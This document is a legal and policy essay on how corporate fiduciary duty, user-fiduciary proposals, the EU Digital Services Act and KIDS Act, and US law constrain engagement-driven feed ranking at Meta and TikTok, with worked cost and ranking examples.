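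Even that test would measure the harm poorly. The experiments so far recorded what participants saw, felt and wrote, but none followed the people the posts were about. The drop in toxic writing is the closest they come to measuring effects on others, because other people read what participants post. A researcher could count how many fewer fans saw the referee's clip, but would have to ask the referee whether the abuse had stopped.

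## What do directors owe shareholders when engagement harms other people?

If a penalty on abusive clips permanently lowers a platform's engagement, people like the football referee benefit and the company's stockholders lose money. Meta is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law determines whether its directors are required, allowed or forbidden to accept such a loss. In 2022, Meta stockholder James McRitchie sued the company's directors, arguing that their fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders already require them to consider harm to the wider economy.

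### The argument in McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

McRitchie didn't ask directors to put the public ahead of stockholders. He argued that for most stockholders the two interests largely coincide.

1. Most of Meta's public stockholders are diversified. In June 2023 institutions owned 75% of its publicly traded shares, and the law requires many of them to spread their investments.
2. A diversified investor's returns depend mainly on the whole stock market, which over time follows the economy.
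3. Meta's pursuit of engagement harms the economy, for example by spreading misinformation about vaccines.
4. That harm lowers the value of stockholders' other investments, possibly by more than the extra engagement adds to their Meta shares.
5. Directors who owe duties to stockholders must therefore take the harm into account.

McRitchie added that Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest, because they held so much Meta stock that they would gain if Meta prospered at the economy's expense. When a Delaware court finds such a conflict, directors may have to prove that their decisions were entirely fair. McRitchie challenged Meta's whole business model rather than a particular ranking change. He proposed that if the court wouldn't apply his rule to every company, it should try the rule on those large enough to affect the economy.

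### A penalty that costs $40 million

Suppose a penalty costs a company $40 million in lost advertising and prevents $100 million of harm. The company would have suffered $10 million of that harm, through lawsuits and departing advertisers, and other people would have suffered the remaining $90 million.

| | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Company | −$40m + $10m = −$30m |
| Everyone else | +$90m |
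| Society as a whole | +$60m |

A director who considers only the company would reject the penalty, although society would gain $60 million from it. Whether a diversified investor gains depends on who would have borne the $90 million of harm. An index fund that owns 5% of every listed company, including this one, would lose $1.5 million on its shares in this company. If half of the harm would have fallen on the other listed companies, perhaps because their staff were sleeping badly, the fund gains $2.25 million there and comes out ahead. If only a tenth would have, it gains $450,000 and comes out behind. The fund breaks even if a third of the harm would have fallen on those companies.

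Even if McRitchie had won, directors could have ignored most of the harm to the referee, because abuse can ruin someone's year without lowering any listed company's profits. Jeffrey Gordon, a professor at Columbia Law School, raises a similar doubt about the lawsuit in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in December 2024. He writes that Meta's algorithms may well cause social harm, but that the effect on an investor's other stocks is "far from clear".

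### Why the court dismissed the case

The judge, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, dismissed the suit on 30 April 2024. He held that directors owe a duty to stockholders only as investors in the company those directors run, whatever else the stockholders own. He called this the single-firm model. He admitted that no Delaware decision had stated it outright, but he found that many earlier decisions made sense only if it was true. He didn't decide whether Meta had harmed anyone.

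Takeovers provide some of his best evidence. A buyer usually pays more than the market price for a company's shares. An investor who owns the same proportion of both companies gains nothing from a higher price, because they lose as a shareholder of the buyer what they gain as a shareholder of the seller. Yet courts ask whether the seller's stockholders received enough. If directors served diversified investors, courts would give little weight to the price and ask whether the merger created value overall.

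*Revlon*, a 1986 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, is also hard to reconcile with McRitchie's theory. Revlon's directors had favoured a bidder who promised to support the value of notes that the company had recently issued to its stockholders. Many noteholders probably still owned shares, but the court found that the directors had breached their duty by helping them as noteholders.

Laster also rejected the claim that owning a lot of Meta stock created a conflict, because Delaware courts generally presume that directors who own shares have interests aligned with those of other stockholders. As a trial judge he could not overturn the Supreme Court's approach, and he doubted that McRitchie's rule would be better. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that what is good for a portfolio can be bad for society. A fund that owns Meta, Snap and Pinterest might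 gain if all three stopped competing and charged advertisers more.

The case's published history shows no appeal. *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors' Fiduciary Duties* (2024), by Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta's directors, summarises the duty as maximising the corporation's long-term value. That matches the opinion, but "long-term" gives directors considerable discretion. Laster wrote that a company whose harm to the economy makes it a pariah can't create durable value for its stockholders, so directors can and should consider such harm when it affects the company's prospects.

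### Changing the duty in the charter

Laster called externalities "a serious concern" but considered company law the wrong tool for them. Companies choose where to incorporate, so any that disliked a stricter Delaware rule could reincorporate in another state. The worry is realistic, since Meta was already exploring such a move when its directors went on trial in a separate case in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court*. Laster agreed with Delaware's former chief justice, Leo Strine, who wants legislatures to regulate the harm directly.

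A company can also choose a different duty for itself by putting it in its charter, the document that founds a corporation and sets its basic rules. Laster drafted sample wording for three kinds of provision:

- a purpose clause that permits only businesses that benefit diversified investors and don't profit at the economy's expense
- a limit on the powers of the company and its directors, so that they can use them only to promote diversified investors' welfare
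- a statement that directors owe their duties to stockholders as diversified investors

All three use the diversified investor as a stand-in for the public, so they would miss much of the harm to the referee.

A public benefit corporation gives directors more freedom to protect outsiders. Delaware requires the directors of such a company to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. They could openly accept the $30 million loss. But the referee still couldn't sue them for refusing to, because only stockholders can enforce the balancing requirement. In a listed company, those stockholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

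### Three penalties under the business judgment rule

The McRitchie ruling means that stockholders can't force Meta's directors to adopt a penalty for the economy's sake. Directors may still adopt one, and the business judgment rule gives them wide protection if they do. A Delaware court presumes that directors without a conflict of interest made a decision on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. Unless the stockholder who sues can rebut that presumption, the court upholds any decision that someone could rationally think was in the stockholders' interests, even if it wasn't the best choice or didn't work.

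Penalties on misleading headlines usually raised long-run retention at Facebook, so directors who care only about the company's value have good reason to want them. In this case, fulfilling their duty to shareholders also serves the public interest.

The long-run effect of a penalty on abuse is unknown. Directors may approve the penalty because they expect it to reassure advertisers or keep users from leaving, and the business judgment rule protects them if they are wrong. It also protects a board that considers the penalty and rejects it. The long-run effects of most disputed ranking changes are probably also unknown, since a two-week test reveals little about the following years.

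A legal conflict arises only if directors know that a penalty will lower the company's value and adopt it anyway. In the $40 million example, they would have to accept that the $30 million loss already accounts for lawsuits, reputation and anything else that might eventually affect the company.

### Testing the third penalty against eBay v. Newmark

The closest Delaware case involves craigslist, a classified advertising website that chose not to make as much money as it could. It charged for very few ads, and its controlling stockholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, wanted to keep it that way. eBay owned about 28% of the company. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a plan that prevented eBay from buying more shares and made its existing stake harder to sell. They said they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture.

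In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down craigslist's shareholder rights plan. Chancellor William Chandler wrote that the directors of a for-profit company couldn't justify the plan with a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's value for its stockholders.

Applied literally to a feed, that reasoning would forbid a penalty that directors admit will cost stockholders $30 million. But such a penalty is an ordinary business decision, more like craigslist's low prices than the plan the court struck down. That plan was a defence against a stockholder, which Delaware courts review under a stricter test than the business judgment rule. The court didn't order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and eBay hadn't asked it to.

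The case therefore matters most for how a board justifies its decision. Directors who record that a penalty will lose $30 million but that they consider it right anyway risk a lawsuit. They would be much safer if they had investigated and honestly concluded that the company would bear more than $40 million of the harm rather than $10 million. A social media company could plausibly believe this now that Meta has agreed to pay the states up to about $17 billion. But the belief must be sincere, because directors who invent a business reason aren't acting in good faith.

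Directors lose most of this freedom when they sell the company. Under *Revlon*, a board that has decided on a cash sale must seek the best price, so it couldn't take a lower bid from a buyer who promised to keep the penalty.

### Gordon's reply

Gordon believes that boards have more freedom than the McRitchie opinion suggests. He agrees that courts can't compel directors to reduce externalities. But he writes that Delaware law doesn't require directors to maximise profit when doing so would create externalities they want to avoid, and that the business judgment rule protects them if they decide to avoid some.

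He argues that boards already consider what their stockholders own elsewhere. Diversified investors can absorb the failure of one company, so they encourage each company to take risks and stick to one line of business. Boards often comply, although someone with all their savings in the company might prefer more caution.

Courts also let controlling stockholders pursue their own aims. In *Sinclair v. Levien* (1971), an oil company took almost all of a subsidiary's profits as dividends, which kept the subsidiary from expanding. The court allowed this because the other stockholders received the same dividend per share. In *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), a controlling family offered to buy out the other stockholders at $25.75 a share. When outsiders bid $27.80, the family withdrew its offer and declined to sell, and the court refused to make the board help the outsiders' bid succeed.

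Gordon concedes that running a company as diversified investors prefer may well produce the highest share price. The $40 million penalty would lower it, so his point about those investors doesn't settle the hard case. The controller cases are more useful because courts tolerated decisions that left a company worth less than it could have been, although the controllers were serving their own interests, not those of outsiders. A court would seldom have to choose between Gordon's view and Laster's, since few boards announce that they are giving up profit.

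### The law is a limit, not a price

Directors have no such freedom to break the law. Suppose a feed could earn an extra $50 million by showing children something that a statute forbids, and the fine is $20 million. Some law-and-economics scholars have argued that managers may treat the fine as a price. Laster wrote that this argument earns "an F in a class on Delaware corporate law", because directors can't be loyal to a company while knowingly making it profit from a violation. In ranking terms, the law is a constraint, not a penalty that enough engagement can outweigh. But the rule helps only where a law applies, and the clip of the referee may be legal.

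Directors also have to watch for violations. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware ruling, they can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems or consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) calls these claims "famously daunting to prove", though in January 2026 the Court of Chancery allowed one based on sexual misconduct to proceed. McRitchie brought a version of this claim, arguing that Meta had no system for monitoring damage to its stockholders' other investments. The claim failed because the directors had no duty to protect those investments.

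The first Caremark case to reach trial was also about Meta. Stockholders accused its board of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations at Facebook, including those behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. They also alleged that the board had agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability. The suit was derivative, meaning that the stockholders sued on the company's behalf and any money recovered would go to the company.

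The trial opened in July 2025, and the two sides settled after one day of testimony. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), the stockholders originally sought at least $7 billion. In April 2026 the court approved $190 million, less than 3% of that. Insurers will pay under the deal, so the directors themselves may lose little. The settlement also spared Zuckerberg from testifying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

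### Stockholder suits over child safety

Stockholders have had little success so far in suits over harm to children. One derivative suit accuses Meta's leaders of failing to rid its services of child exploitation and human trafficking. In June 2024, the Court of Chancery paused it until damages suits in Texas and California had ended (Montgomery, 2024, *Chancery Pauses Meta Suit While Calif., Texas Cases Continue*). The delay is reasonable, since those suits will help determine how much the alleged failures cost Meta.

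Another stockholder, Matt Eisner, claimed that Meta had misled investors about its ability to keep children safe. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2024. According to Insurance Journal (2024), he found that Eisner hadn't shown any economic loss to stockholders and that securities law didn't require Meta to describe every protection it had decided against.

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, faces a derivative suit with claims about both child safety and insider trading. Its directors asked a Delaware judge in September 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that the board had consistently monitored safety risks, according to Law360's *Roblox Brass Seek Exit From Insider Trading, Child Safety Suit*. This is the natural defense to a Caremark claim, because the duty requires directors to try in good faith to monitor risks, even if they fail to protect anyone.

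Even a successful derivative suit would recover only what the company lost, such as fines and settlements. If nobody makes the company pay for a harm, its stockholders have no loss to recover.

### Who has the votes

Gordon thinks the stockholders' vote should be the main check on directors' discretion. But at Meta, Zuckerberg controls 60.6% of the votes with about 13% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. In 2021 a proposal on content governance won 63.1% of independent stockholders' votes but only 19% of all votes. These figures come from *A flawed system and one man's hubris cost Meta shareholders $17 billion* (Behar, 2026), an opinion piece by an activist whose organisation filed the proposal.

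Zuckerberg's control doesn't explain every defeat. In May 2026 stockholders voted on whether Meta should study linking executives' pay to child safety. The proposal's backers held more than $800 million of Meta stock, according to ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that includes many religious groups. It received 3.4% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Even if Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, at most about a tenth of the other votes supported it. A proposal to end the unequal voting rights won 26.5%, which was more than two-thirds of the other votes if he cast all of his against that too. Most of the other stockholders apparently wanted more power, but not so they could tie pay to child safety.

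Zuckerberg may soon be able to sell much of his stake without giving up control. In October 2026 Meta announced a plan to give every stockholder one new non-voting share per share owned. If he sold all his new shares, his stake would fall from about 13% of the company's value to 6.5%, but he would keep all his votes. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) describes a complaint that he "bullied" the board committee that negotiated the terms. Meta answers that the committee was independent, that the whole board approved the plan and that the shares will help pay for AI infrastructure. It has agreed not to issue them while the case continues, and the trial is due in April 2027 (Scott, 2026, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*).

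If he did sell, his share of the $30 million loss would fall from about $3.9 million to $2 million. He would have less to lose from a costly penalty, but also from a fine for harming people. Decisions about the feed would then depend even more on his own views and less on the company's profits.

### Pay in stock

Meta's other directors and executives also have money at stake in its stock price. At the time of the McRitchie case, directors who weren't employees had to own at least $750,000 of its stock. In March 2026 Meta offered executives stock options for the first time since it went public in 2012 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO*, 2026). Five senior executives, not including Zuckerberg, received options to buy shares later at fixed prices from $1,116 to $3,727 each (Fortune, 2026). Meta's stock was then trading at about $671, so it would have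 to rise 66% before even the lowest-priced options were worth using.

The $30 million loss would hardly affect Meta's value. Even if it recurred every year and investors valued it at 25 times the annual amount, it would reduce that value by $750 million, or about 0.05% of the $1.46 trillion that *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* (Hong, 2026) gives for August. A penalty that reduced revenue by 5%, or about $10 billion a year, would matter much more.

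Owning stock also gives executives a reason to care about some harms. Urosevic (2026) reported in *Meta's $16.68 billion child safety settlement is a D&O and tech benchmark* that Meta's shares rose by about 5% before the market opened when it settled with the states in August. That rise was worth roughly $70 billion, several times the cost of the settlement, so investors had probably feared something much worse. An executive who owns shares therefore benefits from avoiding the next such case. Options encourage this caution less, because an option with a strike price of $1,000 or more is worth nothing at expiry whether the share price is $1,000 or $500.

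### Does the doctrine or the incentive do the binding?

Meta's directors told the court in McRitchie that they managed the company for its own value because Delaware law required it. They were right about the overall goal, but that goal determines very few decisions about ranking. Zuckerberg reportedly said he wouldn't extend the reshare change if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. The law also allowed him to extend it and accept that loss for the sake of a healthier service in the long run.

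Tying Meta executives' pay to the amount of abuse in posts would probably affect the feed more than making the company a public benefit corporation. If only the legal form changed, directors could openly approve the $40 million penalty, but the same person would control their election, and executives' options would still reward only a much higher share price. If executives instead lost part of their pay when an independent sample of posts showed more abuse, they would have a strong reason to propose the penalty. The board could defend it under its existing legal duty as good for the company in the long run.

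Incentives and voting control are therefore the main constraints, but company law does bind a board that openly sacrifices profit, sells the company or knowingly breaks the law. Company law also helps create the incentives, since only stockholders elect the directors who set executives' pay, and people like the referee have no say.

The incentive would change if the company had to bear more of the harm. In the $40 million example, the penalty becomes profitable once the company would otherwise bear more than $40 million of the $100 million harm. The directors could then adopt it without conflict with their duty to stockholders.

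## Could duties to users or regulation override the pull of engagement?

Delaware law usually allows directors to protect people like the football referee but rarely requires it. Lawmakers could require it by creating duties to a platform's users or to the public.

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating large online services as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. Patients tell doctors things they would tell few other people and usually can't judge the treatment themselves, so the law stops doctors from using what they learn against their patients. Balkin argues that people are in a similar position with large online services, which know a great deal about them, reveal little in return and invite their trust.

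These duties would be weaker than a doctor's, because a platform could still sell advertising and make money from people's data. But it wouldn't be allowed to win people's trust and then use what it knows about them to harm them. In a 2016 article for The Atlantic, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map service that recommends a route because a pancake restaurant has paid for drivers to pass it.

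How much a duty of loyalty would change a feed depends on its wording. Under the Data Care Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2018, a company would breach this duty only if it used people's data to benefit itself at their expense, and the use either would cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. That might cover a feed that detects a teenager's worries about weight and shows them forty videos a day about skipping breakfast, but probably not one that keeps someone reading misleading headlines all evening.

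### Serving two masters

Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. If a platform earns more when people scroll longer than is good for them, directors who also owed loyalty to users would face a conflict every day. Doctors have conflicts too, such as earning more when they order more tests, but their income doesn't normally depend on keeping patients ill. Khan and Pozen expect courts to resolve the directors' conflict by reading the duty to users narrowly. They also worry that a weak duty would make the companies look trustworthy and reduce the pressure for stronger measures, such as breaking them up.

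Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors don't betray stockholders by obeying a statute that requires loyalty to users, because they owe stockholders only the profit the company can make lawfully. Otherwise, the objection that directors owe loyalty to stockholders would also defeat minimum wages and pollution limits.

That answers the claim that the two duties are legally incompatible, and it fits what Vice Chancellor Laster wrote about directors who knowingly break the law. The practical difficulty remains because loyalty, unlike a numerical pollution limit, is a standard that a court applies years later to a particular case. Directors who want engagement can in good faith adopt the narrowest reading their lawyers will defend. Khan and Pozen are therefore right that a general duty would be weak against a business model, though a more specific one might not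 be.

Even a strong duty to users might not help the referee, because he has no account and the platform would owe him no loyalty. The platform also wouldn't betray the fans by showing them a clip they enjoy and would ask to see again. Balkin presents the duty as one tool to use alongside competition law and other regulation.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, covers harm to the public as well as to users. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains the Act's main duties for "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has about 170 million.

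1. Each year the platform assesses the systemic risks that arise from its design and use. These include the spread of illegal content and harmful effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.
2. It then takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender system.
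3. In its terms and conditions, it explains in plain language the main parameters of its ranking and why some matter more than others.
4. It offers at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.
5. An independent auditor checks its compliance every year.
6. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

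The first two steps cover more people than a duty to users would, because fundamental rights belong to everyone. One clip of one referee is probably too small to be a systemic risk, but a feed that regularly exposed private individuals to mass abuse could be one. The platform would then have to consider people who had never opened the app.

A platform can complete the third step by explaining that viewing time and likes matter a great deal, without publishing a weight for either. X disclosed much more in its August release.

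### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. Two of the three sets of preliminary findings it issued in 2026 concern the feed directly.

In February, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender as addictive features. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools, and parents needed time and skill to use its parental controls. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called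 this account "categorically false and entirely meritless".

The findings of 6 November examined the ranking in more detail. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and considers it harmful when the videos are about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. According to the full press release, IP/26/2361, the Commission suspects TikTok of two breaches: failing to assess this risk adequately and taking measures against it that didn't work.

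According to the Commission release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over users' choice to see less of something. The article also quotes the Commission's possible remedies: disabling viewing time as a signal, relying more on explicit preferences, making controls easier to find and testing the algorithm regularly.

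*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists they had deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" posts. Like the teenager's breakfast videos, each could look harmless alone but do damage through repetition. With help from psychiatrists, psychologists and system-design specialists, the officials studied roughly 20,000 videos. They said that, to their knowledge, no regulator had taken similar action before.

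TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users direct and intuitive control (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The findings were preliminary when the Commission announced them. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. The Commission could also accept binding commitments instead of imposing a fine, as it did in December 2025 over the transparency of TikTok's advertising.

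Researchers at Northeastern University independently tested TikTok's "not interested" button. They trained automated accounts on topics such as cooking, fitness and sports betting by having each watch more than 200 videos. Some accounts then pressed the button on videos about the topic, while others swiped past them. The button reduced the unwanted videos at first, but they could return within minutes once an account stopped pressing it, according to PCWPlus' *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel” gombja*, a Hungarian news report. Because the accounts were automated, the test measured how the feed responded to the button, not whether it harmed people.

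### What happens if viewing time no longer counts

TikTok's weights aren't public, but invented ones can show how viewing time might outweigh a stated choice. Suppose a feed adds 0.01 points per predicted second of viewing and 1 point for an expected like, and subtracts 5 points for an expected "not interested". It can show the teenager either another breakfast video or one about repairing a bicycle.

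| | Breakfast video | Bicycle video |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 40 s → 0.40 | 15 s → 0.15 |
| Like | 5% → 0.05 | 8% → 0.08 |
| "Not interested" | 4% → −0.20 | 1% → −0.05 |
| Score | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Score without viewing time | −0.15 | 0.03 |

The breakfast video ranks first, although the teenager is less likely to like it than the bicycle video and four times as likely to reject it. If the teenager has recently pressed the button and this raises the predicted chance of rejection from 4% to 6%, the breakfast video's score falls to 0.15 and the bicycle video moves ahead. When the prediction returns to 4%, the breakfast video ranks first again. If the score left out viewing time, the bicycle video would rank first at either prediction.

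The remedy fails for a teenager who likes these videos. If the chance of a like is 20% and the chance of rejection is 1%, the breakfast video scores 0.15 without viewing time and still easily ranks first. The Commission describes both likes and viewing as causes of rabbit holes. Limiting how many similar videos someone sees in a day would address repetition more directly, and Meta has already agreed to something like it for teenagers in its settlement with the states.

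Dropping viewing time could also make a feed worse. YouTube adopted it in 2012 because ranking by clicks had rewarded videos that people opened and quickly abandoned. Explicit feedback is scarce, so a feed that relied on it would have much less data to learn from. Surveys like Meta's could supply some of the missing data. Nobody has published a trial of a large video feed that ignores viewing time, so the Commission is right to combine the proposal with regular testing.

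None of these remedies would help the referee, because the fans like the clip.

### When a fine changes the choice

The company in the $40 million example loses $30 million overall if it adopts the penalty, so an expected fine of more than $30 million for refusing would reverse its decision. If the chance of a fine is 10%, the fine must exceed $300 million, which a cap of 6% of turnover allows for any company with a turnover above $5 billion.

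Larger changes are harder to enforce. Suppose a platform earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, and removing viewing time from its ranking there would cut that revenue by 10%, or 2% of worldwide revenue a year. The maximum fine, 6% of annual worldwide revenue, would equal three years of that loss, so a company certain to pay it could roughly break even by delaying compliance for three years. The TikTok proceedings had already lasted two years and nine months when the November findings appeared.

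The Act reduces the reward for delay in two ways. The Commission can consider the length of a breach when it sets a fine, as IT-Online notes in its report of the February findings. If a company ignores a decision, the Commission can also charge up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every further day, two and a half times what the company would save in this example. The Act is therefore much better at stopping a company from defying a final decision than at making it move quickly before one.

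Verfassungsblog's contributors doubt that even large fines deter big technology companies, and the record so far gives them some support. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ranking.

### The EU's proposed KIDS Act

The DSA's duty to protect minors is very vague, as Stephan Dreyer of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, and companies had little idea what it required until the Commission issued non-binding guidelines in 2025. These advise platforms not to rely on implicit engagement signals, such as viewing time, for minors unless they have assessed whether doing so is in minors' best interests, according to *Protection of minors on online platforms DSA Guidelines*, a summary by the law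 firm A&L Goodbody. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls the guidelines the first regulatory framework to separate implicit signals from what users explicitly ask for.

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* (2026), presented in September 2026, would turn much of this guidance into law. Children under 15 couldn't open their own accounts on the social networks and video platforms it covers. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that 13- and 14-year-olds could use only a limited account set up by a parent. Article 9 would forbid designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, including endless feeds without meaningful breaks. These protections would apply to users under 18 and, by default, to everyone whose age the platform hasn't established.

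Accounts differ on how strictly the ranking rule limits engagement signals. Martin reports that platforms couldn't rely *solely* on these signals to recommend content to children, a provision that officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, writes that recommenders must drop implicit engagement signals for minors altogether. Under the rule Martin describes, a platform could add one survey question with a tiny weight and leave the order of videos almost unchanged, while the rule Rijo describes would move the bicycle video above the breakfast video.

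The proposal needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*), so either version could change. The Commission has since also proposed a Digital Fairness Act. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

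### Disclosing what ranking teams are judged by

*Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a Knight-Georgetown working group that included Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, proposes rules for users of every age. It opposes simply requiring chronological feeds, and would instead push companies to rank for "long-term user value", meaning what people would endorse on reflection. Its main proposals are that platforms should:

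- publish the data their ranking uses, the weights, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that design it
- offer every user a feed designed for long-term value, and make it the default for minors
- keep a control group on an unchanged feed for at least a year and publish the results

Disclosing the team metrics is the most useful of these ideas, because many small launches can weaken a penalty without anyone intending it. Suppose two companies publish the same penalty for abuse, but one promotes its ranking staff for increasing the number of sessions and the other for reducing abuse in an independent sample of posts. The first company's penalty is much more likely to weaken over the next 20 launches, and a regulator who could see the team metrics would know to watch that company more closely.

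Disclosure has limits. A company could label a count of returning users "long-term value", even though that count leaves out harm to anyone else. Managers also apply pressure that doesn't appear in any target. Zuckerberg reportedly set his condition on the reshare change in a briefing, and outsiders learned of it only because someone leaked the memo.

A long comparison could expose both problems, but it risks leaving some users without protection. TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to an internal review that Bloomberg reported and Martin describes. The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. A law that requires such experiments should therefore let companies give known protections to everyone and withhold only changes made for other reasons.

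### What American law allows

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws from Texas and Florida that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts for fuller analysis. But the majority said that when a company orders a feed by its own content standards, the First Amendment protects those choices as expression, much as it protects a newspaper editor's. A state can't override them to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

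This makes it very hard for an American legislature to impose an exposure cap on lawful posts that someone has flagged as false or hateful. The government would be deciding which legal opinions get less attention. A company can adopt the same cap voluntarily, and the First Amendment protects that choice.

The majority didn't address feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour, without applying the company's own content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a concurring opinion that such feeds might receive less protection. If so, a company would, oddly, strengthen its claim to free speech by adding penalties for harmful content. No big feed runs on engagement alone, so the exception may cover few of them. States may still argue that one part of a system, such as its use of viewing time, is not expressive.

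#### State laws on minors' feeds

States have mostly avoided the problem by regulating whether minors get a personalised feed, not what it contains. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, requires a parent's consent for one. In 2025 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, refused to block that requirement for the whole industry, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how that feed works. Companies then had to challenge it individually. *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026) reports that TikTok lost the first round of its challenge in 2026. The Ninth Circuit may reverse that ruling. Unless a parent agrees otherwise, teenagers get an hour of the personalised feed a day.

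California went further in September 2026 and banned personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s, according to *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (Stanciuc, 2026). New York will require parental consent for under-18s from 25 January 2027, according to *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds* (Kalau, 2026). These laws can reduce a teenager's exposure without officials having to judge videos, but adults will still see the same feed, including the clip of the referee.

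#### Liability for design

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally stops people from suing a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Plaintiffs have tried to avoid this barrier by suing over the service's design, as the woman who won in Los Angeles did.

Courts disagree about whether ranking counts as design. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a 10-year-old had died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on *Moody* to hold that a recommendation is the platform's own speech, so Section 230 doesn't protect it. The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), about a gunman whose beliefs Facebook had allegedly helped to form. If the Third Circuit is right, a company that defends its ranking as speech makes itself easier to sue for harm the ranking causes.

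Liability could make the company pay for more of the harm, but only where the victim has a legal claim. The referee would struggle to find one even under *Anderson*. He probably can't sue for defamation because the footage is genuine, and mockery is usually lawful.

A settlement can impose terms that a statute might not. In August, Meta accepted time limits and other design rules for teenagers. Stonelake (2026), a former Meta director who has sued the company, takes this as proof in *Meta's Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* that the rules are feasible, but thinks a broad law requiring them would not survive constitutional review.

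### Would governments steer lawful speech?

Critics fear that officials who can change a ranking will use that power to hide opinions they dislike. The US House of Representatives has passed a bill called the KIDS Act, which is separate from the European one (Mackiewicz 2026, *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the ‘Social Reckoning’*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposes the US bill. Mullin (2026), in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online*, writes for the group that the bill would require "government-directed moderation policies for online speech" and that companies would respond to the legal risk by checking everyone's age.

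The TikTok case gives the critics a good example, because the Commission deliberately chose lawful videos. Its officials reply that they don't want TikTok to remove anything. Their main remedy, a feed that doesn't use viewing time, would also apply equally to videos about diets, chess and politics.

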